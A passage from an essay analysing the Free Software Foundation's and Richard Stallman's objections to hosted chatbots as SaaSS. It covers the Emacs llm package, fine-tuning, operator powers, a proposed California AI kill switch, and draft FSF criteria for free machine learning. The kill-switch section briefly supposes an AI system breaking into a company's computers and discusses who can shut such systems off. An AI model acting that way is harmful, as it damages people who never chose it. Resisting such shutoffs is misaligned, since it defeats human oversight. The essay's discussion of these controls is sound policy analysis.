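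Stallman (2023) granted that this was a valid point "at the practical level" but thought the differences were crucial. He argued that people choose to edit Wikipedia and can read it without editing, whereas ChatGPT's users contribute neither voluntarily nor actively, so its developers are taking advantage of them. He added that Wikipedia, unlike ChatGPT, is a community project to produce a free work, which morally deserves support.

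Neither difference comes from the published test, and both are weaker arguments than the answer the test gives. The article Radchenko had cited was about a new way for users to stop OpenAI from training on their conversations. Someone who knows about the setting and leaves training on has arguably volunteered, which undermines Stallman's first point. His second point makes the verdict depend on whether a project is worthy, which is similar to Gromnitsky's complaint about continuous integration. But a volunteer who asks ChatGPT to rewrite a letter is still using SaaSS, and would be even if OpenAI were admirable.

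This is because the test applies to one activity at a time, and here there are two. Rewriting her letter is her own computing, because she could do it on her own computer with a suitable model. Improving ChatGPT, which happens as a by-product, is OpenAI's computing. Editing Wikipedia has no such private part, because nobody can change the public encyclopedia using only their own computer. Radchenko's argument would work for someone who typed into ChatGPT only to improve it, but few people do that.

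### Fine-tuning a hosted model

Hyatt added that customers could pay to fine-tune OpenAI's model, or train it further on their own examples. He called the result "yours" and said the customer controlled the training. For technical reasons, the customer can't separate the result from the underlying model, and Hyatt noted that people would still use it through SaaSS. His point was about how much control SaaSS takes away.

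Stallman (2023) compared fine-tuning to writing patches, or changes, for a standard program. If you could get your own copy of the program, apply the patches and run the result, you would control that version, and under a suitable licence it would be free software. He said the typesetting program TeX works that way. But OpenAI's customers can't get a copy of the patched version, so he called the arrangement "SaaSS all the way".

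He is clearly right under the test, since with a copy of the model you could train it on your own examples and question it at home. But he goes too far when he adds that fine-tuning doesn't really change anything with regard to freedom and control. His essay says that SaaSS users can't change what the program does. A customer who fine-tunes a model can, within the limits the operator sets, unlike someone pasting text into a translation site. Fine-tuning gives her some of what freedom 1 is for, but she still has no copy to keep if the operator withdraws the model or alters the terms.

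### The package today

Stallman wrote on 4 September 2023 that llm belonged in GNU ELPA or Emacs itself once the details were final, because other packages would depend on it. A week later Hyatt announced that he would add the package in its current form, and nobody objected. He set it up in GNU ELPA in mid-September.

Hyatt still maintains the package. GNU ELPA's *llm* (2026) page lists version 0.34.0, released on 14 October 2026, which supports services from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and GitHub, among others, and several programs that run models locally, including Ollama. According to the documentation's section on nonfree LLMs, GNU software should not be promoting them, and the warning is a compromise. In return for supporting nonfree models, GNU gets an interface that will also work with free ones as they appear.

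This section calls the models "non-free" but doesn't mention SaaSS or who controls the computer that runs them. In that respect, the documentation follows Hyatt's August 2023 draft rather than Stallman's. A user can turn the warning off by clicking an arrow beside it or by changing a setting. Stallman didn't object to that, because he expected people to suppress the message once they understood it. But someone who reads only that section before turning the warning off won't have seen his objection to hosted models.

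The documentation is also inconsistent about which models are free. It says that every supported LLM is nonfree except a "fake" one used for testing, which contacts no model. But its sample entry for the Mistral model includes the label "free-software", and the documentation says people can run DeepSeek's model locally "as a free model". It also says that nobody is yet clear about what free software means for LLMs.

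The wording of the warning matters in cases like DeepSeek. If its model is free, a warning about nonfree models would not apply to someone running it at home or to someone sending requests to DeepSeek's server. Stallman would warn only the person using the server.

However, a warning that followed Stallman's rule would be harder to program. The package's Ollama setting looks for a model on the user's own machine by default, but it accepts any other machine's address. Another setting connects to any service that imitates OpenAI's interface, whether that is a company's server or llama.cpp running on the user's own computer. The package could check whether an address is local, but it would then warn people about servers they rent and control themselves, which Stallman doesn't count as SaaSS. To follow his rule, it would have to ask users who decides what software runs on the server.

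## Hosted chatbots from 2024 to 2026: what operators control and what the FSF would accept instead

Stallman's case for a warning in Emacs was about control, so it would apply even to a hosted model that never made a mistake. He also objects to the quality of chatbots' answers, and lists this objection first on his web page of reasons not to use ChatGPT. According to *GNU Stallman, Originally from AI Research, Severely Criticized ChatGPT*, a blogger's translation of the page, Stallman defines intelligence as the ability to know or understand things in at least some domain, and argues that ChatGPT has no such ability. He extended this argument to all LLMs in a January 2026 talk at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Slashdot's *Richard Stallman Critiques AI, Connected Cars, Smartphones, and DRM* quotes him as saying that "you can't trust anything that they generate".

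The GNU Project's argument that chatbots lack understanding is independent of its argument that hosted services deny users control, and its glossary, *Words to Avoid (or Use with Care)*, puts the two in separate entries. Under "Artificial Intelligence", the GNU Project calls it "folly" to see a correct answer to any real question in ChatGPT's output. Under "Cloud Computing", it tells readers never to use SaaSS because SaaSS denies them control over their computing, however well the service works. Running a chatbot on one's own laptop avoids the control problem but doesn't make the chatbot understand any more than it would on a company's server.

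The claim that the answers are worthless has become harder to defend. In 2026, language models produced proofs for mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and proof-checking software confirmed every step. In its glossary, the GNU Project accepts the name "artificial intelligence" for a system that detects a medical condition in images of tissue, because scientists validate the results against experimental tests. A computer-checked proof has passed a stricter test, so the GNU Project could concede the point under its own standard. Stallman's advice not to trust a model's output is still sensible when nobody can check it, as with many questions people ask chatbots.

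Better answers don't weaken the control argument and may strengthen it, since people depend more on a service that works. In his August 2026 interview with Hall, which also covered LLMs and SaaSS, Stallman recalled that by 1983 most computer users had learned to see software companies' power over them as normal and legitimate. He said they rarely thought that things could be different, even when that power hurt them.

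### Google's AI in schools

The FSF's most recent criticism of a hosted AI service makes little use of Stallman's categories. On 19 November 2026, Zoë Kooyman, the FSF's executive director, published *The real-life risks of relying on proprietary software* (Kooyman, 2026) in response to Google's announcement that schools refusing its AI would also lose access to Google Search. She argued that companies offer schools software at no charge as bait, store years of students' work and email, and change the conditions once leaving is hard. Her other example was Microsoft, which had just removed email from the no-charge version of its education suite. Her argument is close to Stallman's financial argument against SaaSS.

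Kooyman describes the problem as proprietary software and doesn't mention SaaSS. Another FSF post from that month, *Aaron Swartz's legacy lives on, but who profits from it?* (O'Brien, 2026), also calls the companies' LLMs proprietary. "Proprietary" is easier for the public to understand than "SaaSS", but it hides some differences between services. A chatbot that summarises a pupil's notes is SaaSS. Email isn't, because it is communication, and Stallman also exempts web search. If Kooyman's account is right, Google is using a service that isn't SaaSS to push schools into accepting one that often is. Kooyman's broader complaint about dependence covers that kind of pressure, but the SaaSS test doesn't, because it applies to one activity at a time.

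She also cites a week of outages at Microsoft, Apple, several banks and others as evidence that people are wrong to trust centralised systems. She doesn't show that proprietary software caused the outages. A school's own server can fail too, although that wouldn't cut off service at every other school.

### How operators have used their powers

*LLM Censorship and the Dangers of SaaSS* (2024), an essay on Jason Self's website, describes how a chatbot's operator can restrict users' access, monitor what they do, and filter or manipulate the answers they get.

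When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users complained that they preferred GPT-4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The removal had the effect that Stallman attributes to a universal back door. A nonfree program running offline would have kept working, so in this respect the service was worse than an ordinary nonfree program.

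But companies have ordinary reasons for retiring a model, such as the cost of running it, so the episode isn't evidence of abuse. The restoration shows that customers have some influence, though OpenAI still decided who got the model back. Developers of free software abandon old versions too, but anyone with a copy can keep using it or pay someone to maintain it.

A user who trusts an operator's privacy promises also has to trust that no court will override them. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected, and its duty to keep new conversations ended that September. Until then, it could not carry out many of the deletions users requested.

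The order required OpenAI to keep the conversations, not to publish them, so it doesn't show that anyone misused them. The risk also isn't unique to SaaSS, since a court could give the same order to an email provider. A court can also order someone to preserve files on her own laptop, but then she knows about the order and can contest it herself.

Self began his essay with the power to filter, after someone told him that Gemini and ChatGPT refused to discuss certain controversial topics. Refusals are weaker evidence against hosting, because developers also train downloadable models to refuse some requests. But users can train a downloaded model further or keep an older version, while users of a hosted model have to accept whatever filter the operator applies that day. Self thinks the refusals matter less than the control that lets operators impose them.

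### Who should hold a kill switch?

California is considering a law that would require operators to have one of these powers. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a study of new AI safety rules, including a proposal that companies build an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch", for the most advanced ("frontier") models. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order came amid alarm over rogue AI incidents and revived parts of a bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024. Five days later, Newsom announced the experts who would carry out the order, and they had two months to produce a guide (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

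Greg Farough, the FSF's campaigns manager, replied on 27 September. Hall (2026), in *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches*, quotes him as accepting the idea of a shutoff, because "having control over the technology we use" is part of software freedom. But he worried about who would have access to it. He thought the plan would centralise power over people's computing, especially in the companies that provide the models. Newsom wanted an independent organisation to verify that the switches worked, but Farough didn't trust even a well-intentioned one to do this. Hall takes him to mean that only the person using the software should be able to activate the switch, and thinks Farough should take that position if he doesn't already.

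An off switch that only users could operate wouldn't address much of what worries the public. An AI system that breaks into a company's computers harms people who never chose to use it. The user may be the attacker, or may not notice what the system is doing. Only the operator can stop every copy on its servers at once. But the operator loses money whenever its model is off, which is a good reason to have an outsider test the switch. Farough distrusts any verifier, which leaves that problem unsolved. Publishing the source code would help somewhat, but outsiders still couldn't confirm what was running on the operator's servers.

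His objection is much stronger for models that people run themselves. The operator of a hosted model can already turn off its own computers, so a law requiring it to be able to do so quickly gives it hardly any new power over its users. With an open-weight model, a central shutoff would have to work inside copies on other people's machines, which would make it a universal back door in Stallman's sense. It would also conflict with freedom 1, because anyone allowed to change the program could remove the switch, and a law against removing it would make a free version impossible. Kay (2026), in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, added that a kill switch might not be technically feasible.

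The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, was friendlier to the order. In *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI*, Alajaji, Noble and colleagues (2026) welcomed it as a chance for a needed conversation about AI's potential harms, though that doesn't amount to endorsing a kill switch. The FSF has also engaged with AI safety, announcing in its monthly newsletter, *Free Software Supporter* (2024), that it would serve on an "artificial intelligence" safety consortium.

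### What would make a model free

The FSF's remedy for SaaSS is for people to run free software on computers they control. Applying this to a chatbot requires deciding what users need in order to control a trained model, a question the FSF left open in its call for papers on Copilot. In October 2024 it announced that it was writing criteria for free machine learning applications. It avoids the term "artificial intelligence" because it doubts that these systems are intelligent.

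The FSF's main condition, quoted by the news site FOSS Force, was that it would not call an application free unless "all its training data and the related scripts for processing it" respected the four freedoms. This is stricter than the standard Stallman had given the Emacs developers a year earlier, under which the Apache licence on a model like MPT-7B could be enough.

Kooyman and Krzysztof Siewicz, the FSF's licensing and compliance manager, presented the work in progress at FOSDEM, a free software conference in Brussels, in February 2025. *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications* listed data and model parameters among the parts of an application that aren't software but still affect users' freedom. Freedoms 1 and 3 were the difficult ones, because a trained model has no source code in the ordinary sense.

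The speakers considered it insufficient to let people train a finished model further. They argued that more training wouldn't remove a bias the model had learned, so users need to be able to retrain it from scratch, which requires the original data. But they also said they weren't machine learning experts, and they asked the audience whether it is really impossible to remove a bias without starting again. An important part of their case for releasing the data therefore depends on a technical claim they hadn't settled. Even if that claim is wrong, people can study the data to find out what a model learned from.

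Very few people could afford to retrain an LLM, as pabs pointed out in the Copilot discussion. The FSF speakers answered this sort of objection by saying that LLMs are only one kind of machine learning, and that many smaller systems use manageable amounts of data. The speakers didn't want to lower the standard for everything because of the hardest case. They preferred one that developers could work towards, even if some current models could never meet it.

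They also wanted every application to count as either free or nonfree. This is hardest to maintain when the training data is private. The FSF's 2024 announcement, as quoted in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, gives personal medical data as an example. The FSF would call a system nonfree if its developer withheld such data. Although the FSF considers nonfree software unjust, it said that using the system "could be ethically excusable".

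The Open Source Initiative maintains the rival definition of open source, and its definition for AI doesn't require developers to release all the training data. A participant who defended its position in that discussion argued that the concession brought the two organisations close together. But the FSF speakers at FOSDEM said they didn't support the Initiative's conclusion. They also hadn't worked out the exception. When an audience member asked about a system for detecting images of child sexual abuse, whose training data nobody should distribute, they said they were asking themselves the same question. They hoped a firm rule would push developers to find solutions they wouldn't look for if they had an easier option.

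The speakers set no deadline but told the audience that the work wouldn't take years. Almost two years later, the FSF doesn't appear to have published final criteria. The May 2026 version of the Free Software Directory's *Machine Learning Team* page describes the work as still in progress, and the directory's editors judge only the software part of an application. The December issue of the FSF's *Free Software Supporter* (2026) doesn't list finished criteria either.

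### What the FSF asked of Anthropic

The FSF has nevertheless been using a fairly definite list of what users need for control. In April 2026 it criticised "Responsible AI" licences, which conflict with freedom 0 by forbidding harmful uses of a model such as surveillance and crime prediction. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the FSF's complaint that the licences also don't require the items on this list, which include the complete training inputs, the training settings, the trained model and the software's source code.

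The FSF had asked Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for the same things a month earlier. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company for downloading pirated books to train its models. Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money* explains that the court ruled the training was fair use but left the downloading for trial, and that the parties settled for $1.5 billion. *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026) reports that the judge approved the settlement on 20 July and overruled all 53 objections.

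The books apparently included *Free as in Freedom*, a biography of Stallman to which the FSF holds a copyright. The book's licence already lets anyone use it for any purpose without payment. The FSF wanted Anthropic to give every user the training inputs, the model, the settings and the source code. It wrote only that if it took part in such a lawsuit and found that Anthropic had violated its copyright and licence, it would request "user freedom as compensation". Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* makes this sound more aggressive than it was.

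If Anthropic agreed, people who sent Claude a document through Anthropic's website would still be using SaaSS, but they could then avoid it by running Claude on their own computers.

### Four ways to summarise a private document

Suppose a woman wants a summary of a confidential contract. Summarising it is her own computing, since she supplies the document and could summarise it at home with a suitable model. The table gives verdicts on four ways of doing this, based on the FSF's provisional conditions for the model.

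| How she does it | Is the client free? | Is it SaaSS? | Does the model meet the FSF's conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot website | Usually not | Yes | No, if the company keeps the model to itself |
| The same hosted model through a free client | Yes | Yes | No, for the same reason |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | Yes, if she picks a free one | No, if she chooses the software | Only if the training data and code are free too |
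| Open-weight model on her laptop | Yes, if she picks a free one | No | Only if the training data and code are free too |

A chatbot website's client is typically JavaScript that the company hasn't released under a free licence. A user who wants a chatbot to read a contract can avoid that JavaScript with gptel or Ellama, two free programs for using LLMs from Emacs, both listed in the Free Software Directory. She can then check and change what the client sends, but the company still receives the contract and chooses the model that processes it. Copilot's chat extension, which is also free software, has the same limitation.

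Using the rented server is SaaSS unless she chooses its software. If the rental company provides and controls a ready-made chatbot, using it is SaaSS even if the model is open-weight. Either way, the contract is on someone else's hardware and the owner might be able to read it, which may be her main concern with a confidential document.

If she runs the model on the laptop with no outside connection, the contract stays with her, but she has to use a smaller model than the hosted ones. Running the model there also doesn't make it free in the FSF's sense. Most developers of open-weight models publish the parameters without the full training data. Even a developer who wanted to publish everything would have trouble meeting the FSF's condition, because text collected from the web usually belongs to many copyright holders, and the developer can't give users the four freedoms over other people's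 writing.
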